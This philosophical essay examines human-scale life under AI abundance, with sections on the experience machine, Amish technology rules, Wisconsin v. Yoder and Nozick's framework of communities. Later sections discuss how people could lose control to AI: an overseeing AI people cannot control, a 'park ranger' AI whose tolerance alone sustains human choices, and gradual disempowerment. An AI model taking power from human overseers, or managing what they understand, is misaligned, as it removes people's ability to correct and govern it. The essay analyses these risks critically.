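Alexander's *Book Review* presents Bostrom's proposals as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Someone with no objection to engineered bliss could walk in the woods at sunrise feeling the joy of a first child's birth and Einstein's excitement at relativity. Someone who thought bliss too passive could study art with the judgement of a great critic. If she ran out of interesting art, she could change what interested her. She might also be content with repetition, as Bostrom suggests the pleasure of a cup of tea renews itself even after more than 160,000 cups.

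Malleability could spoil some of the other sources. Alexander imagines a computer that can predict exactly how much a person will lift after a year's training, from her genes and her exercise plan. Weightlifting would then be a contest to follow a plan without missing a session. If athletes had artificial bodies, the richest might buy the best one. Religion is also vulnerable, since it is unclear what confession would mean to someone who could edit out her sinfulness. People could prevent some of this by agreeing not to alter themselves, so artificial purposes and traditions may depend on human limits more than Bostrom's list suggests.

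Whether people should switch off boredom also depends on what it is. If boredom evolved only to make people look for food and mates, nothing is wrong with switching it off. But it may sometimes be a sign that an activity isn't worth a person's time, and switching it off would then be like numbing a broken leg without setting it. Joe, the man who spends his life counting blades of grass, would enjoy himself more if a pill made the counting fascinating, but his life would still seem to lack something.

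The wish for purpose raises the same problem. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value, which people whose effort was redundant could not do. Bostrom replies that people could still direct themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and asks why that shouldn't be enough. For many lives it plausibly is. A woman who spends forty years watching birds with real understanding has not wasted those years, even if no bird is better off. But a nurse who wants to relieve suffering wants it to end and wants to help end it, and appreciating the good satisfies neither wish.

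### The experience machine

Nozick published a thought experiment in 1974 that challenges the view that feeling fulfilled is enough. In the version quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a machine could give a person any experiences she wanted, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace. While connected, she would believe it was really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse to connect, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

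Most people do refuse, but perhaps not for Nozick's reason. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias best explains the refusals. To test for this bias, Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and being offered the chance to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

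Weijers then tried to remove the status quo altogether in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). In the scenario, a stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and the machine half was more enjoyable. Participants had to say which life would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* gives the result for 82 people, and the table lists it with the other results.

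| Experiment | Situation | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life as a rich artist | 50% |
| Weijers | Choosing for Boris | 54.5% |

The Monaco result is the most revealing, because half of the students preferred to stay in the machine even though real life would also have been very pleasant. Neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure would explain that choice, so they must have been attached to the lives they already had. De Brigard considers this attachment a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith has replied that it is reasonable, because anyone who leaves the machine loses the people and places she knows. Cohen's principle would support Smith, though the friends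 in the machine may never have existed.

The results still don't show that reality is worthless to people. Nearly half of Weijers's participants recommended the real life to Boris although it was less enjoyable and no more familiar. About one student in eight chose prison over the machine, but that is only about three people if the groups were of equal size. Responses to the machine also depend on details that shouldn't matter much to someone who cares only about pleasure. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that produced similar experiences and another that improved a person's overall functioning. People were more willing to take the pills than to enter the machine, so part of the original refusal may have been dislike of being wired up in a tank.

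"Contact with reality" also covers several different things. A person in a simulation may be alone or with other real people, may or may not know that she is in it, and may be badly or only slightly mistaken about the world. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to people who find meaning in Second life, an online virtual world. But they know the world is virtual and meet real people there, so they keep most of what Nozick's machine takes away. This suggests that a simulated workshop could preserve much of what matters in handwork if it were full of real apprentices, but not if the person were alone with invented admirers.

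Nozick's objection does not apply to malleability, because a woman who has removed her wish to be useful need not believe anything false. She knows that nobody needs her beans, and she doesn't mind. Someone who still thinks she has lost something must say that being useful was good for her whether or not she wanted it. That kind of claim is plausible for knowledge or friendship, but less so for hoeing.

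If a person freely lets a machine edit her desires, and the changes are safe, this counts heavily against the necessity reading for effort and handwork. It counts less against that reading for autonomy, because she needs to be governing herself when she makes the decision. The option reading still holds, since other people may want to keep their boredom. The safeguard reading becomes more important if desires can be edited, because people who no longer mind being helpless would be slow to notice if someone took advantage of them.

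### The apes who hoped for bananas

A more ambitious critic can accept that human-scale goods are real but argue that they are tiny. Bostrom imagines great apes debating whether to evolve into humans, with plenty of bananas high on the list of advantages. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but the apes would have failed to foresee nearly all the other benefits of being human. He and Ord make a similar point about a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, who could not have foreseen music, humour or poetry. People today may likewise overrate hand-baked bread and well-made chairs because they cannot foresee much greater goods.

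The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops the idea by dividing visions of a perfect future into two kinds. *Concrete utopias* have familiar details and are often human in scale. One of his friends hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Carlsmith mainly objects that such visions are too small, because they imagine present life with the problems removed. *Sublime utopias* present the future as something people can't yet understand. They avoid the apes' mistake but risk having no content, much as "eternal union with God" excites fewer people than seeing their families again.

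Carlsmith starts from life's best moments. Most people have had a few experiences of love, beauty or joy that were much better than ordinary life, which shows that life can be at least that good. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, nowhere near a physical limit, and small changes to brains separate mice from monkeys and monkeys from people, so it would be surprising if the best experiences available to human brains were the best that any mind could have.

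This is a strong argument against the necessity reading. Most people think that a human life contains goods an ape cannot imagine, and it would be odd to insist that there are no goods beyond the human ones. An excellent life might have no tools, tasks or village. But it doesn't follow that anyone should give up the life she has to become, or make way for, something greater.

Bostrom and Ord accept that a radical enough enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person. They answer that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. The comparison works better for gradual change than for sudden change. A girl of six becomes a woman of thirty over thousands of days, and she can connect each day with the one before. She also would have no good life ahead of her if she stayed six forever. A woman of sixty who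 wakes up with a mind a million times larger may remember her earlier life only as well as people remember being two.

Alexander describes a story in *Deep Utopia* that raises a related problem. A rich man leaves his fortune to his space heater, and the trustees gradually make it superintelligent. A character asks what they should have done if the heater, soon after it could speak, had asked to go back to being a heater. The later superintelligence might be glad the trustees had refused. But if a successor's gratitude were enough to override a person's present objection, we could justify replacing almost anyone.

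The greater goods may also not be good for the people now deciding. Carlsmith thinks a person who fully understood them would recognise them as a greater form of what she already loved. He concedes that he might be wrong, because human values may be too limited to extend to such goods. If so, the enormous minds would have splendid lives by their own standards, but present people would have no more reason to become them than an ape has to want to attend the opera. This possibility is easy to miss in the story of the apes because only humans tell it, and the apes that stayed apes gained no poetry and lost much of their forest.

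The last difficulty is that some changes can't be undone. Even if technology could restore someone's old mind, she might no longer want it back. Her approval of the new one would prove little, since she might approve just as warmly if her desires had changed for the worse. Bostrom and Ord answer worries about risk by pointing out that uncertainty includes unexpected benefits as well as harms, but people can often wait and learn more before they decide. Suppose civilisation could last a million years, all of them equally valuable once the change had succeeded, and a mistaken change would destroy all that value. Waiting a thousand years would give up about 0.1% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a mistake by more than 0.1 percentage points.

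This calculation is about the future as a whole, so it offers little to a woman of sixty who could have something wonderful now and may not live another thousand years. If she understands the risk and harms nobody else, there is a good case for letting her make the change first. Her neighbours would then have reason to stay as they are for a while, because they could compare her new life with her old one, which she may no longer be able to do herself.

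## How a society could keep human-scale lives possible

People can stay as they are only if the conditions around them allow it. The woman with the bean patch needs land, seed and someone to teach her, and some of what she values depends on how other people live. Four arrangements might protect a life like hers. They differ mainly in who limits AI use and what a person can do if the limits don't suit her.

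| Arrangement | Who limits the use of AI | What someone who wants less AI does | What someone who wants more AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual choice, with AI always available | Each person, for herself | Refuses it, often alone | Uses it |
| A community that restricts technology by agreement | The members | Joins, if the members will have her | Persuades the others, or leaves |
| Limits built into everyone's surroundings | A government, or whoever controls the AI | Nothing, as the limits already apply | Goes without |
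| Many societies under a shared framework | Each society, within common rules | Moves to a stricter society | Moves to a laxer one |

### Options that harm the people who refuse them

Leaving the choice to individuals seems the fairest approach, because nobody has to give anything up, but having more options can still harm people. Those who like mending coats can ignore the machine that does it better. In "Harmful Options", another of his Fun Theory posts, Yudkowsky argues that only a perfectly rational being could never be harmed by an extra option. Anyone else has to spend effort comparing the options and may choose badly. He illustrates how fewer options can help with a chess program, which would be unbeatable if its only legal move were always the winning one. People also have to resist temptation, which he illustrates by interrupting the post to ask whether the reader would rather watch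 a surprising video.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described another drawback of new options in his essay "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982). Someone who gains an option becomes responsible for whether she uses it, and other people may press her to use it. Once doctors could test for genetic disorders before birth, parents who refused the test could face blame for having a disabled child. The woman could face milder blame if she took a week to mend her brother's coat, because now that the machine exists, he would be cold only because she likes sewing.

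She loses some things even if she never uses the machine. Her brother has one too, so he doesn't need her to mend anything, and she can't change that by refusing hers. A community can also lose shared places. Suppose 60 households want to keep a village bakery open, and it needs 40 customers a day. Each household means to shop there but takes free bread from its machine two days in five, when people are tired. An average of 36 households come each day, and the bakery closes although all 60 wanted it. If they had agreed to use the machine only one day in five, the bakery would have had 48 customers a day and stayed open.

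Banning bread machines would also save the bakery. But a ban would harm a man whose arthritis keeps him from walking to the shop, and a neighbour who would rather spend the morning painting. Neither of them promised to support a bakery. Someone is harmed whether a machine is allowed or banned, and which harm is greater depends on what the machine does. Going without free bread is a small hardship compared with dying of leukaemia for lack of a cure. An agreement among the 60 households avoids this problem if it binds only those who accept it.

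### How the Amish decide on a technology

The Amish, a Christian group, have lived by such agreements for generations. They accept some new technology. Michigan Public (2013) describes an Amish man in Pennsylvania who checked his voicemail about four times a day and whose shop had a propane-powered forklift, hydraulic saws and cordless drills.

Each Amish district, a congregation of about 20 to 40 households, has its own *Ordnung*, a set of mostly unwritten rules. According to Elizabethtown College, which has a research centre on the Amish, Old Order Amish rules forbid members to own cars, televisions or personal computers, or to take electricity from the public grid. Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that members formally review the rules twice a year, before communion. A bishop can't decide for them, though he can affect how fast things change.

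The Amish judge a technology mainly by what it would do to their community. Donald Kraybill, a scholar of the Amish, told Michigan Public that they ask whether it will strengthen their life together or tear it down. Amish America's *Do Amish use technology?* lists some of the dangers they see. A device may bring in outside values, distract people from their families, or remove the need to rely on others in the community. It may also save so much labour that children never learn the value of hard work.

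This test catches harms that an individual buyer has little reason to consider. A man buying a ladder thinks about whether he will use it, but doesn't consider that he may stop talking to the neighbour who used to lend him one. The district can also address such harms, because neighbours need each other if nobody has the machine. The woman with the bean patch can't bring that about by herself.

Rules about a tool can depend on where people use it. Nolt gives the example of a church that bans power tools from a woodworker's home shop but lets a contractor use more equipment when he builds houses for outsiders. Some Amish men in Holmes County, Ohio, have drawn a similar line for AI. Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* reports that they use it at work for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. A 19-year-old who sells chickens said he couldn't lie in bed asking it questions, because he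 didn't have it at home. One historian guessed that fewer than half of the county's Amish were online, and that under 10% of those had tried AI.

Someone has to enforce the rules. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* contrasts companies that watch people online to sell them things with the Amish, who are watched by neighbours who agreed to the same rules. This arrangement is an advantage for a member who shares the district's aims, but it may be little comfort to one who has changed her mind, since she can't escape her neighbours by going offline.

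The agreement also doesn't bind outsiders, on whom the Amish depend. They use public roads and modern hospitals, and many sell to customers who have computers. One of the Holmes County men, Ian Wengerd, runs a metal-fabrication company that has about 30 staff and takes government contracts. He said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents directly. Wengerd's firm already combines human workers with AI assistants, partly because its rivals could do the same.

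In a world of abundance, the Amish might lose these customers but would no longer need their money. Free goods would be a greater threat than competition, because a family that could get everything from a machine would not need its neighbours. The Amish have refused this kind of help before. Many objected to state insurance because they wanted to care for their own members, and in 1965 Congress exempted the self-employed among them from Social Security.

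### Who stays and who can join

A restricted way of life can last alongside a rich and tempting one. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, almost a third more than in 2017. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults.

High retention doesn't necessarily mean that people are content. According to MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, fewer than 6% of children leave the more traditional groups, compared with about half in the most progressive. Kraybill's explanation is that members of the traditional groups live in more secluded places and find the outside world distant and intimidating. Leaving is a smaller change for young people from progressive families. More people may also stay because stricter communities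 offer a better life.

A community can keep its young people even when their work changes. In the Amish settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, Greksa (2002) found that the share of adult children who left the church fell from about 30% among those born in the late 1920s to 5% among those born in the 1960s. Over the same period, most men there moved from farming to wage labour. So a human-scale community may not depend on one traditional trade, though this one did keep its religion.

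Religion may matter a great deal to whether a community lasts. The anthropologist Richard Sosis studied 200 communes founded in nineteenth-century America and found that 39% of the religious ones still existed after twenty years, compared with only 6% of the secular ones. Communities based only on a shared hobby, such as baking, might not last long.

Joining the Amish is much harder than staying. Amish America's *Study* reports that the demographers Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff found only 154 outsiders who had converted in almost a century, and many of them later left. Their count excludes people from closely related churches and converts in Latin America. The Amish don't generally look for recruits, and newcomers usually have to learn a German dialect. But 24 of the 154 had joined a few churches in Maine that hold services in English, so a community can make itself easier to enter.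 Communities that don't do so protect a way of life for people born into it but do little for outsiders who come to want it as adults.

### The children who did not agree

An adult who joins a strict community consents to its rules, but her children don't. The best-known legal case on this is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three Amish and Mennonite fathers took their children out at 14 or 15, after the eighth grade, because they thought high school would draw them away from their faith. A court fined each father five dollars, and the case eventually reached the US Supreme Court.

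The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that another year or two of school would do little for children whose parents were training them for Amish life, but would seriously interfere with the parents' religion. He saw no evidence that those who later left the Amish became a burden on society. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she herself objected to high school, and nobody had asked the other two what they wanted. Douglas wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that the decision could permanently shut her out of that life. Burger answered that the state had prosecuted only the parents.

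The philosopher Joel Feinberg later drew on such cases to argue that a child has a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should keep her important options open until she can choose for herself. By this standard, the Amish offer some choice. They baptise only adults, and *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* describes a period from about the age of sixteen when young people are free from their parents' and the church's supervision. But most spend it with other young Amish, and none of them can easily make up for the schooling they missed. Leaving becomes harder after baptism, since a church may shun members who break their vows.

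No upbringing keeps every future open. A child whose machine does everything for her may never develop the patience to learn a craft, much as an Amish child may never learn enough physics to become an astronaut. Abundance would make the Amish child's problem easier to solve, because a good AI tutor could teach her physics at twenty and she wouldn't need a job in the meantime. But losing her family if she left her community would be as painful as ever, and a society couldn't force them to keep seeing her. To protect her, it could require communities to tell children about other ways of life, guarantee a home and an education to everyone who left, and forbid communities to punish people for leaving, except by refusing their company.

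### Limits for everyone

A law can stop outsiders from undercutting people who want to live differently. Sunday closing laws did this in much of Europe and America. A shopkeeper could take the day off without losing customers to a rival, because the rival had to close too. Governments could limit AI in a similar way, for example by keeping machines out of infant schools. Yudkowsky's proposal for a world with better and more stable rules would go further by building the limits into everyone's surroundings.

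Such limits tend to suit the majority. In Philadelphia, Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers closed on Saturday because of their faith and on Sunday because of the law, so they lost two days' trade where Christians lost one. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1961. People who dislike a law can at least break it. Shops in England and Wales openly defied the Sunday trading laws for years, which helped get the laws relaxed in 1994. If an AI made a rule impossible to break, people would lose this way of showing that the rule was bad.

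David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, and a co-author proposed a different version of the idea in 2025 as a conservative approach to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. They object to utopias in which AI adapts everything to each person and nobody has to compromise. They would rather have AI help lasting communities maintain their norms and manage their quarrels without eliminating conflict. A child whose parents forbid her to stay out late may be hurt, they argue, but she also learns that somebody cares enough to set a limit. This goes beyond Cohen's conservatism because it values conflict and restraint as well as particular existing things.

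But people learn nothing from many painful limits. Teachers once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, and the children were better off when the teachers stopped. Manheim and his co-author do not say how an AI should tell a limit worth keeping from one like that. A critic made the more basic objection that communities that keep their old norms will lose resources to those that drop them. Only a power that ruled everywhere could prevent this, and conservatives would hardly want one. Manheim replied that the essay was about what kind of future to aim for, not how to get there. He added that a conservative future didn't have to exclude AI that powerful, and that he didn't want a future in which nothing ever changed.

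### Many societies under one framework

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that no single society could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Henry Ford alike. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can form communities, join any that will accept them, and leave. A community can set much stricter rules than the framework does, so one village could ban machines while another let them run everything.

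Nozick supported this with a thought experiment in which people can create any world they like by imagining it, but everyone in that world can do the same and move out. A man who imagines himself as a king with adoring subjects will soon be alone, unless they think his kingdom is the best world they could live in. A world lasts only if nobody in it wants to leave for another.

Nozick acknowledged that real communities are different. People can't wish them into existence, moving is expensive, and one community may attack another or keep its members from learning about the alternatives. He thought children posed an especially difficult problem, because they need to know what else exists and their parents may not want them to. Abundance would make it easier to found a village or move to one, but it would also make aggression more dangerous. A society that let its machines multiply freely could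 become thousands of times more powerful than a village of bakers, and the village couldn't make it follow the rules.

The framework would need an enforcer stronger than any of the societies in it. Nozick gave this job to a minimal state. Some people who work on AI safety hope instead for a single overseeing AI, which would protect gentle cultures from ones that are better at spreading. Unless people could control that AI, it would be another of Pettit's kind masters.

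Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed a less centralised arrangement in 2025. They doubt that reasonable people would agree on one ethics however long they talked, so they don't want developers to build a single set of values into every AI. They would let communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, keep revising those norms, and share authority among many overlapping bodies. Under this arrangement, the bakers' village could have an AI that declines to bake.

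This would help adults who agree with their community, but the problem of children remains in a new form, because sharing power among many bodies doesn't settle which should prevail when they disagree. Suppose a thirteen-year-old girl in a strict village asks the AI to teach her algebra, which the elders forbid. If it refuses, it enforces their decision more reliably than any human teacher would. If it agrees, some higher authority has overruled the village.

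The philosopher William MacAskill has more recently suggested postponing the choice of a final society. He uses the word *viatopia* for an intermediate state that is on track for a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. People in such a state would be rich, safe from catastrophe and able to reflect on their values, and would keep a wide variety of futures possible. Human-scale communities would be useful there because nobody can learn from a way of life that has disappeared. But these communities need land that others may want, so even a society that postpones the final choice has to decide some of what to keep.

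### A self-governing community or a reserve

A protected community might govern itself, or it might be more like a wildlife reserve. The park ranger scenario, from a recent piece of speculative writing, describes an 81-year-old in a mountain cabin in Colorado in 2078, when AI runs civilisation. Wolves have returned to the forest, and dragonfly-sized drones pass overhead, perhaps to check the air or count the elk, but never bother anyone. This person is healthy and feels fine, but has no influence on where the world is going.

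The scenario contrasts a park ranger, who guards the boundary and lets the animals find their own food, with a zookeeper, who feeds them and chooses their mates. The old person's life has something of both, because the cabin wakes them with slowly brightening light and has coffee waiting. A village could ask the ranger to stay at the boundary and still not be independent. If the villagers voted to dam the stream and the ranger stopped them to protect the elk, they would learn that their earlier decisions had stood only because the ranger didn't object.

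The Amish are not a reserve in this sense, because they can vote, sue the government, buy land and change their rules. Three Amish fathers who had been fined five dollars each won against their state in the US Supreme Court. The Amish also pay taxes and supply things that other people want. A village in a post-instrumental world would have the same rights only as long as something much stronger respected those rights.

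*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests judging how serious this would be by whether people could reverse it. People could remain numerous and prosperous yet lose their influence over civilisation, but they would be permanently disempowered only if they had also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. Formal authority would not be enough, so a human parliament that could in theory switch the ranger off, but whose members understood only what the ranger told them, would probably not give people a realistic means of regaining it.

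Some writers want to speed up the development of technologies, such as encryption, that help small groups protect their boundaries. Critics object that encryption can't protect a secret from someone strong enough to force its owner to reveal it. The best protection may therefore come from what people decide while AI still depends on them.

### How people could lose control without a coup

That period may end without anyone noticing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can do all of this better, these systems will no longer need people.

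People could lose their influence over society without any AI rebelling. A firm that keeps people in charge loses business to a faster one that doesn't. The successful firms then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for others to keep people in charge. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often true of governments that rely on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist these pressures to lose out to those who don't.

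Human-scale life might flourish for a while. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the cultures of Indigenous peoples in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. Machines could give potters better clay and help them find admirers around the world, while other machines took over decisions about land and energy. In a more extreme version, people couldn't afford necessities because AI companies would outbid them for land and energy.

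Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this treats people as onlookers. Workers and voters who see what is happening will organise, as the Luddites did when they broke machines in 1811 and Hollywood's screenwriters did when they won rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union and China regulate AI differently from the United States. So the loss of control might stop or reverse in some places, or lead to open conflict.

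Organised resistance could well change the outcome, and Kulveit and colleagues give it little space. But the examples also support their argument. The screenwriters could strike because the studios needed them. The Luddites had less bargaining power, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. People have no leverage in a strike if nobody needs their work. National differences help more, because other countries can copy one that keeps people in charge, but that country may come under pressure to stop doing so if its rivals grow much faster.

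### Who pays for the land

Even a society that welcomed less efficient ways of life would have to decide who pays for them. The Amish already feel this pressure in the price of farmland. Elizabethtown College lists the search for affordable farmland among the main reasons the Amish start new settlements, and they started 43 in the past year. Their population doubles about every twenty years, so they will need roughly twice as much land each generation unless more of them give up farming.

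Suppose a family farm is worth $1 million, and land prices rise by 30% a year because companies are bidding for land to build data centres and solar farms. After twenty years the farm is worth about $190 million. The family can stay if they own it, but a 1% property tax would cost them $1.9 million a year. Their three younger children, who want their own farms, can't buy any. The family's way of life will end with their generation, even though nobody has banned it or taken anything from them.

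The family could move to worse land, or taxpayers could help it stay through subsidies or tax exemptions. The law could also reserve the land for farming, in which case people who wanted it for something else would go without. Subsidies are the least secure option, because the family would depend on whoever paid them. Kulveit and colleagues make the same objection to redistribution in general, because it gives the state economic power over people who have none over the state. Ownership would be safer, particularly if communities acquired land before prices rose and the law exempted it from tax. But this would favour people who already had land or money, and there would have to be some limit on how much land a growing community could claim.

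People who want the land may also have a strong case. If a power station there would run a laboratory that saves a thousand lives a year, it's hard to tell the patients that a field of hand-grown beans must come first. A society could reasonably ask the growers to move if equally good soil were available elsewhere. Asking them to move would be much harder to justify if the power were for a faster version of a game.

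In the very long run, a civilisation that could collect most of the sun's light would give up almost nothing by leaving the whole Earth to people who wanted to live on a human scale, because the planet receives less than a billionth of that light. Until then, everyone is competing for the same surface. One AI safety writer has imagined letting those most attached to the Earth keep it in exchange for their share of the stars, while others moved to newly made planets just like it. An interviewer objected that this resembled moving Native Americans off their ancestral land because there was equally good land across the river. People who love a particular valley would not regard a perfect copy as a fair replacement, and some of them would have to leave if more wanted to stay than the valley could hold.
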